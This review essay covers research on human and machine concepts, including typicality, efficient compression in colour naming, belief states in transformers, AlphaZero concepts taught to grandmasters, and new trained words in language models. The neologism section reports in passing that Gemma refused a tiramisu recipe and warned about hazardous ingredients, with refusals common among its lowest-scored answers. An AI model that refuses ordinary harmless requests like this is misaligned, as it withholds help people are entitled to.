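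Lake and Murphy would accept a language model without a body, as long as its representations could describe the world once somebody connected a camera. They think that text-only representations fall short of even this. A model may place "knife" near "blade" and "sharp", but those words are represented only by their relations to other words. Someone without a knife who opens a parcel with her keys understands that other objects can sometimes do a knife's job, and she has to know about the shape and hardness of keys to see that they will work.

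Lake and Murphy considered whether a model might learn from billions of sentences what it needs to know to combine concepts and revise beliefs, and they ran some tests. People judge that losing money is more typical of empty stores than of stores in general or of empty things, so they must be drawing on knowledge of how stores work. Lake and Murphy checked 15 such cases in GPT-2, a decoder model from 2019, by comparing the probabilities it gave to each property. GPT-2 matched people on seven, but it gave "are rusty" a higher probability after "new saws" than after "ancient saws". BERT did badly on a test of 31 animals, and its answers to the singular and plural questions disagreed for about half of them. For example, it predicted that squirrels are mammals but that a squirrel is a bird.

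These failures are now mostly of historical interest, since current models don't make mistakes like this about squirrels. Newer models also reproduce some of the explanatory structure that Murphy and Medin cared about. People distinguish properties that things have because of their kind, as when ducks lay eggs, from properties that are merely common, as when cars have radios. In *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), all twelve models rated the first sort of property as more characteristic, and nine models' rankings of seven types of statement followed the human ranking. The models gave these ratings when asked, so the results don't show whether they use the distinction when they act.

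The points about seeing, acting and having goals don't depend on how well GPT-2 did, but they apply to models trained only on text. Systems that also learn from images or from acting in an environment need separate tests. Lake and Murphy are mainly asking whether language models could serve as theories of human psychology. They accept that a system can be very useful without human-like meanings, and suggest only that such meanings might help it do better.

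### The argument from unforeseen tasks

Taken together, this research supports an argument for keeping detail:

1. People face many tasks that they could not have foreseen when they formed their concepts.
2. A representation tuned to one objective tends to discard whatever that objective does not reward.
3. Later tasks will need some of what it has discarded.
4. Keeping some detail that has no use yet is therefore worth the cost, provided the cost is low enough.

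Barsalou's basketball example shows how people might keep details they rarely use. He suggests that the word "basketball" always makes people think of roundness, but makes them think of floating only when the context involves water. Someone could play basketball for years without needing to know that basketballs float, but could use that knowledge to stay afloat if their boat sank with a basketball on board.

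Lake and Murphy illustrate the second step with an image classifier, ResNet50, rather than a language model. It correctly identified all the ordinary umbrellas in a set of pictures. They then showed it photographs of animals such as frogs and monkeys sheltering from the rain under leaves and flowers. A person might not call a leaf an umbrella without prompting, but would immediately understand how it serves as one. For these photographs, the classifier's median rank for "umbrella" was 181st out of 1,000 labels, and it never ranked the label higher than 42nd. The classifier had learned what umbrellas usually look like, which was enough for its training task, but not what they are for.

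A small calculation illustrates the trade-off. Suppose there are eight kinds of bird, one for each combination of three traits: whether it flies, sings and nests in trees. You see a bird, keep some information about it, and later have to answer a yes-or-no question about one of the traits. A bird's typicality is the number of these traits it has, from none to three.

| Information kept | Bits | Correct if the question is always about flying | Correct if the question could be about any trait |
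|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Whether it flies | 1 | 100% | 67% |
| Its typicality | 1.81 | 75% | 75% |
| Whether it flies and whether it sings | 2 | 100% | 83% |
| All three traits | 3 | 100% | 100% |

One bit is enough if you know the question will be about flying, but if you don't know which question is coming, each trait you keep adds about 17 percentage points of accuracy. So the argument for keeping detail works without assuming that people are irrational or that storage takes no resources.

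The usefulness of detail for action and explanation doesn't justify keeping all of it. If there are 30 traits instead of three, and the question is about one of them chosen at random, each trait kept adds less than two percentage points to the chance of answering correctly. The more varied the possible tasks, the less any one detail is worth in a single decision. Whether it is worth keeping then depends on how many decisions lie ahead, how much is at stake in them and how easily the system can store it.

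### Is typicality the detail that pays?

The argument shows that some extra detail is worth having, but not that this detail is typicality, which the embeddings were found to lack.

In the table, knowing a bird's typicality is better than knowing nothing, but it takes almost as many bits as knowing two of the traits and gives fewer correct answers. Once you know all three traits, typicality adds nothing. For example, if you already know that penguins swim and can't fly, learning that people consider them poor examples of birds won't help you predict what a penguin will do. Real traits tend to occur together, unlike the ones in the table, so both typicality and any single trait would tell you more about real birds.

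Typicality is more useful to someone who knows very little. If a friend mentions a bird you have never heard of and says it is a very typical one, you can guess that it flies, sings and nests in trees without your friend having to list these traits. People can communicate this efficiently without storing typicality, as long as they can work it out.

Barsalou explains typicality gradients as the result of a comparison that people make when they think about a category. This would explain why even categories that hardly anyone has thought about before have gradients. The gradients also shift with the situation. Solomon and colleagues report that when Barsalou and Sewell asked American students to take the perspective of a person in China, the students' judgements of which birds are typical changed dramatically. Casasanto and Lupyan (2011), in *Ad hoc cognition*, go further and suggest that people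 may construct all their concepts afresh each time they use them. Even if only Barsalou's more modest account is right, a system could keep whatever detail action and explanation need and still have no fixed typicality structure for an embedding study to find.

A representation can also have a human-like structure but leave out most of what people need to know to use a word. In 1973, Rips, Shoben and Smith turned people's similarity ratings into simple maps of birds and of mammals. The distance on the map between an animal and its category's name predicted how long people took to confirm that the animal belonged to the category, which is a standard sign of typicality. But the two main dimensions of the mammal map seemed to be size and how predatory the animal is. Lake and Murphy point out that these are not enough to pick out a sheep, which people can recognise from a drawing that shows neither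 its size nor whether it is predator or prey.

The second step of the argument also fits language models imperfectly. Next-token prediction is a single objective, but it involves many more tasks than labelling photographs does. People write about blunt knives, broken handles and opening parcels with keys, and training a model to predict all of this text well rewards keeping a great deal of detail about knives. The argument is strongest against systems whose training rewards only a few distinctions. For language models, it is strongest where people rarely write down what a task requires, such as how hard to grip a wet knife.

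## The view that efficient compression is what makes concepts usable

If storing detail takes effort, a mind has to choose what to keep. Some researchers think the most useful categories preserve the most relevant information in the fewest bits. Rosch proposed an early version of this idea, which she called "cognitive economy", in *Principles of Categorization* (1978). She argued that categories should give people as much information as possible for as little mental effort as possible. If you treated every bird as unique, nothing you learned about one would help you with the next, but if your only category was "thing", you could apply it effortlessly and learn nothing. Rosch added that people gain nothing from telling things apart when the difference doesn't matter for what they are doing.

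Rosch did not quantify either side of this trade-off, but Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018) quantified both for colour words in *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution*.

### A speaker, a word and a listener

Their model describes a single exchange:

1. The speaker has a colour in mind. People don't perceive colours exactly, so her meaning, $M$, is a spread of similar colours rather than a single point.
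2. She chooses a word, $W$. The probabilities $q(w \mid m)$ that she picks each word for each meaning make up the colour vocabulary of her language.
3. The listener hears the word and infers which colours she probably had in mind, by averaging the meanings she might have used it for.

In symbols, the vocabulary's complexity is $I(M;W)$ and its accuracy is $I(W;U)$, where $U$ is the actual colour. An efficient vocabulary minimises

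$$I(M;W)-\beta\,I(W;U).$$

This is the information bottleneck with colour as the relevance variable. The word depends on the colour only through the speaker's meaning, so accuracy can never exceed complexity. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, therefore, no vocabulary does better than a single word for everything. Above 1, some distinctions add enough accuracy to justify their complexity. Separate words for two almost identical shades would still add complexity but hardly any accuracy, because the speaker's spreads for them overlap. The highest possible accuracy at each level of complexity forms a curve that no vocabulary can rise above.

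### How close colour vocabularies come to the limit

Most of the data came from the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named the same 330 colour chips. Zaslavsky and colleagues added English. They placed the chips in CIELAB, a standard model of human colour vision in which the distance between nearby colours reflects how different they look. They left 15 languages out of the quantitative evaluation because these had too few responses per chip.

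On average, languages fell short of the best possible trade-off by only 0.18 bits. The best-fitting value of $\beta$ averaged 1.03, just above the point where having more than one word becomes worthwhile.

To test whether any sensible vocabulary would come this close, the researchers made 39 altered versions of each language by rotating its words through the hues, which kept the pattern of categories but shifted it to different colours. The real language came closer than all 39 altered versions in 93% of cases, and closer than most of them in the rest.

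The calculation also requires an assumption about how often people need to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues estimated this from the naming data. That could have made the languages look more efficient than they are, so they tested each language with an estimate from the other languages. When they assumed instead that people need all colours equally often, the average shortfall rose to 0.24 bits and the ideal vocabularies looked less like the real ones.

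One clear mismatch between the theory and real languages concerns yellow, which in the theory should be among the first colours to get its own word. Languages with few colour words tend to have words for black, white and red, but no dominant word for yellow.

The ideal vocabularies also have blurred boundaries. In the optimal solution, the probability of using a word for a meaning is

$$q(w \mid m)\propto q(w)\,e^{-\beta D[m\,\|\,\hat m_w]},$$

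where $\hat m_w$ is what the listener infers from the word, and $D$ measures how far this is from what the speaker meant. For a colour halfway between blue and green, either word loses about the same amount of information, so speakers should sometimes use one and sometimes the other. Speakers in the survey did just that in many parts of the colour range. Shani and colleagues treat nuance and efficient compression as rivals, but here efficient compression produces graded categories. How consistently people name a colour is a different measure from how typical they rate it, though the two probably go together.

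### Containers and animals

Colour could be a special case, since everyone with normal vision perceives it in much the same way. Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues (2019), in *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding*, therefore applied the same model to names for household containers. No standard measure of how similar two containers are exists, so they built one from how 65 Dutch speakers had sorted photographs of 192 containers into piles. The names came from Dutch and French speakers who had named the containers in the same photographs.

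The shortfall was 0.16 bits for Dutch and 0.18 bits for French among people who spoke only one of the two languages. When the researchers shuffled the containers at random among the names, the shortfall rose to about 0.30 bits, and each real language did better than all 10,000 of its shuffled versions. Dutch and French speakers name containers in similar ways, so the two results are closer to one test than to two independent ones.

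Participants were also told to ignore what was inside the containers, so a vocabulary can be efficient by this measure without helping anyone tell a container of bleach from one of lemonade.

The evidence on animals is weaker. Cecil Brown surveyed 144 languages and proposed that languages gain words for fish, birds and snakes before words for mammals and for "wugs", his term for worms and bugs. Zaslavsky and colleagues used features that people associate with animals as the relevance variable and gradually raised $\beta$. The ideal categories split in an order that matched parts of Brown's sequence. But critics have questioned the accuracy of Brown's data, and matching the order in which categories appear is an easier test than measuring how efficient particular languages are.

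### Efficient vocabularies that no human language uses

Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, showed that efficiency alone does not single out human colour categories. They generated 800 artificial vocabularies by choosing random colours as the centres of categories and letting membership fade with distance, keeping complexity within the range of the surveyed languages (0.84 to 2.65 bits). All the artificial vocabularies were close to the limit of efficiency, and they tended to be closer than the real ones, yet 38% of them looked unlike any language in the survey.

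This makes the 93% figure less impressive. Rotating a real vocabulary misaligns its categories with the uneven shape of colour space, but almost any set of compact categories in that space seems to be efficient.

Something else must therefore push languages toward the particular efficient vocabularies they have. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, found that neural networks playing a colour-discrimination game also reach efficient trade-offs, and that this depends on having to use discrete words. Carlsson and colleagues note that these networks' colour categories didn't always look human. In their own simulations, each generation of networks communicated about colours and taught its vocabulary to the next. The resulting vocabularies were efficient and more like human ones than the random vocabularies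 were.

People show a similar drift. *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression* (Imel, Culbertson and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses experiments in which participants learned made-up words for colours, or for circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line. Each participant learned from a sample of the previous participant's answers, then labelled the whole set. The labels were random at first and moved toward the limit of efficiency, even for the circles, for which participants had no ready-made categories. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky report a similar drift in some language models.

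The participants did not have to communicate with each other, so the tendency may come from learning rather than from a need to be understood. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik, 2026) surveys explanations of the features that languages share, including ease of learning and efficient communication. These two explanations are hard to separate here because a vocabulary with a few compact categories is likely to be both easy to learn and efficient.

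The circles also show that an efficient vocabulary can be useless. Two of the twelve chains ended in vocabularies that made no distinctions. Such a vocabulary has zero complexity and zero accuracy, which puts it exactly on the theoretical limit.

### People learning new categories

In colour naming, the relevance variable is the colour itself. Many concepts also have to predict something that you can't see, such as whether a mushroom is poisonous. Imel and Zaslavsky (2024), in *Optimal compression in human concept learning*, built a model with both requirements. If concept $c$ stands in for item $x$, the error is

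$$d_\alpha(x,c)=\alpha\,\ell(x,c)+(1-\alpha)\,\lVert x-\hat x_c\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat x_c$ is the average of the items under the concept, so the second term measures how badly the concept reproduces the item's features. The term $\ell$ measures how badly the concept predicts the item's label, and $\alpha$ sets their relative weight. The best set of concepts minimises $I(X;C)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}[d_\alpha]$.

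They fitted this model to three classic experiments. In one, people learned to sort drawings of rocket ships that differed in their tail, wings, nose and porthole, and then sorted new ones. The model explained 93% of the variance in their answers with two adjustable numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It also reproduced an effect closely related to typicality, in which people confidently sorted a ship they had never seen that had all the most common features of its category.

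As $\beta$ increases, the model goes from summarizing many items in one average to keeping a separate record of every item. Psychologists have long argued over whether people store a summary of a category or memories of its members, and in this model the two are opposite ends of a scale set by $\beta$.

The model did less well in the other experiments. For ellipses that varied in shape and brightness, it explained 82% of the variance, while two older models with more adjustable parameters explained over 99%. In the remaining experiment, it ranked six sorting tasks by difficulty mostly correctly, but it failed to predict that a rule combining two features would be easier than three of the other tasks. Many earlier models also fail to predict this.

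Other accounts of this kind also fit human learning. Fass and Feldman's *Categorization Under Complexity* earlier explained category learning as a search for a short description of the examples. The model in *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, by MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026), matched the results of three sets of classic experiments at least as well as several older models did. These fits are good evidence that people's categories behave like compressed representations, at least for small sets of simple objects, but weaker evidence that people compress optimally, because researchers choose the models' parameters after seeing participants' answers.

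### Why human categories look efficient in one study and inefficient in another

The colour research and *From Tokens to Thoughts* reach opposite verdicts on human categories, but they measured different things.

| | Colour research | Shani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | Names that speakers gave to colour chips | Word lists and ratings from the 1970s |
| Source of the coordinates | A model of human colour vision | A language model's embeddings |
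| What a good category preserves | Information about the colour | The positions of words among the embeddings |
| Boundaries | Graded, from how often speakers use each word | Sharp, with one category per item |
| What human categories compete with | The theoretical limit, and rotated versions of the same vocabulary | Clusters fitted to the same embeddings |

In the formula for $d_\alpha$, setting $\alpha$ to 1 gives the information bottleneck, in which a concept only has to predict the label. Setting it to 0 leaves squared distance, the distortion that Shani and colleagues used. Imel and Zaslavsky point out that when $\alpha$ is 0, it is unclear how anyone could learn categories suited to a task, because the task doesn't affect the score. They considered three ways people might generalise to new items, and for each one the best-fitting $\alpha$ was well away from both 0 and 1.

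In the earlier example of eight mushrooms, sorting by colour and sorting by poison are equally complex, so whichever has the lower error is more efficient. With the original colour numbers, sorting by poison has the lower error only when $\alpha$ is above 0.96. If the colour numbers are ten times smaller, it has the lower error whenever $\alpha$ is above 0.20. Whether the same categories are efficient therefore depends on how much the label counts and on the units for colour.

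However, the colour results don't show that "furniture" or "weapon" is an efficient category. To test that, researchers would need to get coordinates from people, perhaps through sorting tasks like the one for containers, and choose a relevance variable, such as what people use the objects for.

On this view, compression doesn't have to conflict with the argument for keeping detail. If people will face many different tasks, the relevance variable covers them all, and an efficient representation keeps whatever helps with them. The disagreement is about which relevance variable a system ends up serving. The colour studies don't settle this either, because they define accuracy as recovering the colour the speaker had in mind. A vocabulary could reach the limit of efficiency and still use one word for ripe and unripe fruit, if the two look similar enough.

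### Good prediction requires tracking causes

For a language model, the natural relevance variable is the text that comes next. Predicting that text can require working out what is causing it.

Suppose you are watching someone toss a coin, which is equally likely to be one of two kinds. One kind is fair. The other lands at random on its first toss and then repeats that result forever. You see four heads in a row. A fair coin does this with probability 1/16, and a repeating coin with probability 1/2, since only its first toss is uncertain. The two kinds started out equally likely, so

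$$P(\text{repeating}\mid HHHH)=\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12}{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{16}}=\frac89.$$

The repeating coin is certain to land heads again, and the fair coin has an even chance, so the probability that the next toss is heads is

$$\frac89\cdot 1+\frac19\cdot\frac12=\frac{17}{18}.$$

| Tosses so far | Probability that the coin is repeating | Probability that the next toss is heads |
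|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| H | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| HH | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| HHHH | 8/9 | 17/18 |
| HHHHT | 0 | 1/2 |

Someone who always predicts an even chance needs five bits to record five tosses, while the ideal predictor needs about 3.8 on average. It saves bits only by adjusting its predictions to the evidence about the coin, although it never sees what kind of coin it is.

The ideal predictor also compresses what it has seen. There are 16 possible sequences of four tosses, but it needs to distinguish only three cases: all heads, all tails and everything else. The 14 mixed sequences all show that the coin is fair, so they lead to the same predictions. By compressing them into one representation, the predictor recovers this fact about the world.

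To predict later tosses well, a system has to keep track of the coin even when this makes no difference to the next toss. For example, the next toss is equally likely to be heads or tails both before any tosses and after HHHHT, but the chance that the next two tosses match is 3/4 in the first situation and 1/2 in the second.

A system could in principle get all these probabilities from a memorised table instead. With one row for each sequence of 20 tosses, the table would need more than a million rows, so a system with limited space would do better to track the coin. Researchers can't tell from the system's predictions alone which method it uses, so they have to examine its internal workings.

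Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict sequences from artificial sources whose hidden states they knew. For a source with three hidden states, an ideal observer's belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Across all the sequences the source can produce, these points form a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle, and the same fractal appeared. They also used a source for which different beliefs can give the same probabilities for the next token, like the coin before any tosses and after HHHHT. For that source, they recovered the beliefs by combining the activity of several layers.

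In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied how such networks compute these beliefs. A transformer processes the earlier tokens in parallel, while the ideal observer updates its belief one token at a time. They found that the first attention layer approximates the ideal observer's belief in parallel, and that later layers refine the approximation.

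These experiments support the prediction argument well for simple sources. Written text is much harder to test because nobody can list all the hidden states behind it, including what the writer knows and wants and what happened in the world she describes. A linear map also shows only that the information is present in a network, and the network may not use all of it.

### What a good predictor can ignore

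Suppose some of the coins have a poisonous coating that doesn't affect how they land. Knowing which ones are poisonous matters to anyone who might put one in their mouth, but it doesn't help predict tosses. If nothing in the data depends on the coating, a system that learns only from that data can't discover that the coating exists.

A fact can also appear in a text and have no effect on what follows. Suppose a market trader's records list each mushroom's colour, then whether its stem has a ring, then its price. Only the poisonous mushrooms have rings, and the price depends only on colour. A predictor has to learn how common rings are, but once it has read whether a particular mushroom has one, it can discard that information without predicting the price any worse. If the relevance variable is the rest of the text and half the mushrooms have rings, keeping the information would take up one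 bit without improving prediction. The most efficient representation therefore drops it, even though it is the only recorded detail that identifies the poisonous mushrooms.

Ordinary next-token training doesn't penalize a network for the amount of information it keeps, so the network might keep the ring by accident. But the training objective doesn't reward keeping it, and Conklin and colleagues argue that training removes information of this kind.

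Models that learn from large amounts of text are better placed to learn about rings, because other writers do mention them when they warn about poisonous mushrooms. But how much this knowledge improves a model's predictions overall depends on how often it affects the text. If knowing about rings saves one bit once in every million tokens, it reduces the average loss by a millionth of a bit per token. Slightly better predictions of where commas go could easily reduce the loss more. Someone picking mushrooms would care far more about rings, because overlooking one could lead her to eat a poisonous mushroom.

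## The view that concepts unlike ours can be just as usable

Neither the argument for keeping detail nor the argument for compression requires a machine's concepts to resemble human ones. A mushroom picker has to keep whatever information identifies the poisonous mushrooms, but can usually keep it in more than one way.

Suppose again that mushrooms are red or brown and that only the poisonous ones have rings. A person would probably record each mushroom's colour and whether it has a ring. A machine might record the colour and whether the mushroom is "odd", meaning that it is red or has a ring, but not both.

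| Mushroom | Red? | Ring? | Odd? | Poisonous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red with a ring | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Red without a ring | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Brown with a ring | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brown without a ring | No | No | No | No |

Colour and oddness together identify the poisonous mushrooms just as well as colour and ring do. The machine's rule is that red mushrooms are poisonous unless they are odd, and brown mushrooms are poisonous only if they are odd. People who follow this rule will avoid being poisoned, even if the rule sounds strange to them.

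Explanation is harder. Someone holding a red mushroom with a ring might ask whether it would still be poisonous if it were brown. A person changes the colour, keeps the ring and correctly answers yes. A machine that changes the colour but keeps "odd" the same ends up considering a brown mushroom without a ring, so it answers no. To answer correctly, it also has to know that changing a mushroom's colour changes whether it is odd.

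### Sharing a concept without sharing its structure

Some philosophers think two people can have the same concept even if they believe very different things about it. In Tyler Burge's classic example, a patient suspects that he has arthritis in his thigh. He is mistaken, because arthritis affects only the joints, but his word still refers to the same disease as his doctor's, partly because he would accept the doctor's correction. Burge and Hilary Putnam developed this view, which is called social externalism.

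The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that diagnoses people from what they type and has never seen a rash. To have the concept of a rash, it would need to carry information about rashes as part of its job and be able to recombine what it represents. For example, if it can represent a red calf and a swollen ankle, it must also be able to represent a swollen calf and a red ankle. If it then adjusts its use of "rash" to match how experts use it, its concept refers to the same thing as ours. On this argument, GPT-3 doesn't have the concept, because its only job was to continue text. An instruction-tuned model might, if its developers trained it to help people with problems outside the text.

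If this is right, a machine could have our concept of a bird without sharing any of our judgments about which birds are typical. But having a concept in this sense doesn't make it usable. Burge's patient has the concept of arthritis, but he thinks he has arthritis in his thigh and may rub cream there. Sharing the concept with his doctor does let the doctor correct him.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) also dispute the argument in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, which language models lack, and that deferring to experts doesn't remove this requirement.

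A machine's concepts might also refer to things that ours don't. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever also start from externalism, but they think existing theories of meaning are modelled too closely on humans. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they consider how people could communicate with a system whose internal states have "alien" (non-human) contents. "Odd" would be a mild case, because one sentence can define it. In a summary of this work, they describe much of it as exploratory, and they aim largely to convince readers that alien contents are possible. Kim (2024), in *ChatGPT Does Not Mean Anything, Yet*, argues that on Cappelen and Dever's own theory the outputs of current language models have no meaning. Researchers have to look inside a real machine to find out whether it has unfamiliar concepts that are worth having.

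### Finding unfamiliar concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible sequences of moves. Many of its concepts are familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports strong correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations.

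Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people don't already have. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, so their method would miss anything the network stores in another form. They searched as follows:

1. Take two late versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, and find positions where they prefer different moves. The gap was 75 points on the Elo rating scale, which means the stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker.
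2. For each position, record the continuation that AlphaZero's search prefers and some that it rates lower.
3. Find a vector $v$ that is higher along the preferred continuation than along the others.
4. Look for other positions where the same vector separates the preferred continuation from a worse one. These serve as examples of the concept.

If $z_t^+$ is the network's activity $t$ moves into the preferred continuation and $z_t^-$ is its activity at the same point in a worse one, the third step is to

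$$\text{minimise } \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for every } t.$$

Minimising $\lVert v\rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, tends to produce vectors that are mostly zeros and so use few of the network's features. The two sides of each inequality must differ by some margin, or the zero vector would satisfy them all. For plans that prevent something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

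This produced many candidates, which the researchers narrowed down with two filters. The first was teachability. They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on some of a concept's example positions and tested it on the rest. Before this training, it chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the example positions. It learned the concept faster from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. It also improved more on random positions, so part of what it learned was probably general chess skill. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

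The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted the main directions of its activity for each set. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed its vector more accurately than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. However, "novel" here means only that the concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones. A grandmaster might know such an idea well but rarely have the chance to play it.

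### Teaching them to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, where the right answer was the move AlphaZero chose. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

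| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to solving 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. If eight gains, three ties and two losses add up to 11 puzzles, the standard error across the 13 concepts must be at least 0.32. In a cruder check that ignores the size of the changes, if each of the ten scores that changed was equally likely to rise or fall, eight or more would rise between 5% and 6% of the time. The improvement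 is probably real, but four players are too few to establish how large it is.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. The experiment had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions from AlphaZero's games. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lessons may just have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. Because AlphaZero's choice counted as the right answer, a player could also gain points by getting better at guessing what AlphaZero would do.

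In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, where Black could chase it away by advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. This route takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and still have the better position. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

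Chess suits this kind of experiment unusually well because it has fixed rules and a program that can judge every move. AlphaZero learned from winning and losing, whereas a language model learns from human writing, so the language model's concepts may be less alien. The method for finding concepts also relied on AlphaZero's search, and a language model has no built-in search tree that ranks good plans above bad ones. The experiment therefore supports the general claim that people can benefit from a machine's unfamiliar concepts, but it is weak evidence about language models.

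Unfamiliar representations can also be less usable than they first appear. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy. In the deeper layers, which drive its stronger play, accuracy fell to 50–65%. But the network drops to nearly amateur level at Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting positions, so whatever its deeper layers represent works much less well in a slightly different game.

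### New words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues used examples to teach AlphaZero's concepts, which had no names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining the missing words. They accept that a long enough description might capture any machine concept. But if English had no word for "house", you would have to describe one every time, and you couldn't form "houseboat". A new word also warns people that the machine concept may differ from the human one. If researchers call something in a model "sentiment" because it resembles positive sentiment, people will tend to assume that it matches the human concept.

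The method adds a word to a model's vocabulary and uses it in ordinary requests, such as "Give me a ___ answer". Training adjusts only the new word's static embedding until the model produces the desired kind of answer. The model therefore behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

In one trial, researchers had Gemma, an open model from Google, score its own answers out of 5, then trained a new word for the kind it scored highly. Answers that were "extremely" good in this sense averaged 3.8, and "extremely not" good ones averaged 3.2. Asked for a tiramisu recipe of the second kind, Gemma refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. The answers it scored lowest were often refusals. The word revealed something about Gemma's standards, but someone could have learned the same by reading its highest- and lowest-scoring answers.

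*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test. The researchers trained words for seven qualities, including brevity, flattery and incorrectness, and measured how far each word moved a newer Gemma model from its usual behaviour toward the training examples. On average the words covered 92% of the distance. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant, had a stronger model condense its replies into a description, and used that in place of the word. The descriptions covered 83% of the distance, while the best one-word synonyms Gemma gave covered only 39%.

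Some of the synonyms make little sense to people. In an early trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

But these self-reports may not reveal much about what a word has come to mean. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of the one for "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The embedding for flattery started as "single", and its synonyms included "unique". These synonyms look like leftovers from the starting words. The description of the word for incorrect answers was an instruction to reply with random words or strings of characters. That instruction scored even better than the trained word, although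 gibberish is different from a mistaken answer, so a description can evidently have the right effect without conveying the concept.

People already have concepts of brevity and flattery, so a better test of an unfamiliar concept was a word for answers that Gemini, a stronger model, gives a higher probability than usual. Requests with this word succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt used a few examples instead. People can therefore use a word to control a quality they would struggle to recognise themselves.

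Later work has extended the method, but the self-reports remain unreliable. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that new words steered a model better than a common form of fine-tuning did with the same data and settings. When they asked the model what a word meant, it occasionally replied with words it had made up. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a similar problem with trained vectors that replace a whole prompt. Asking the model to put these vectors into words works surprisingly well, but the model often gives a generic answer, such as "You are a helpful assistant". *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trains a word that the model can produce as well as read.

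### Can people explain anything with them?

The main objection to this view is that a concept might work well for a machine but explain nothing to anyone else. A machine could pick mushrooms safely for years by colour and oddness without its owner learning anything about mushrooms.

In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a standard for machine learning that covers whether people can use what a machine has learned, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) revives it. A weak learner gets better at predicting from data, while an "ultra-strong" one also communicates what it has learned so that people can use it. The grandmasters' results come close to meeting this standard, because the grandmasters found moves they had previously missed. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person can sort new cases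 by a machine's concept. The grandmasters didn't attempt this, and it would have been hard, since Schut and colleagues concede that it may not be clear what the puzzles for a single concept have in common.

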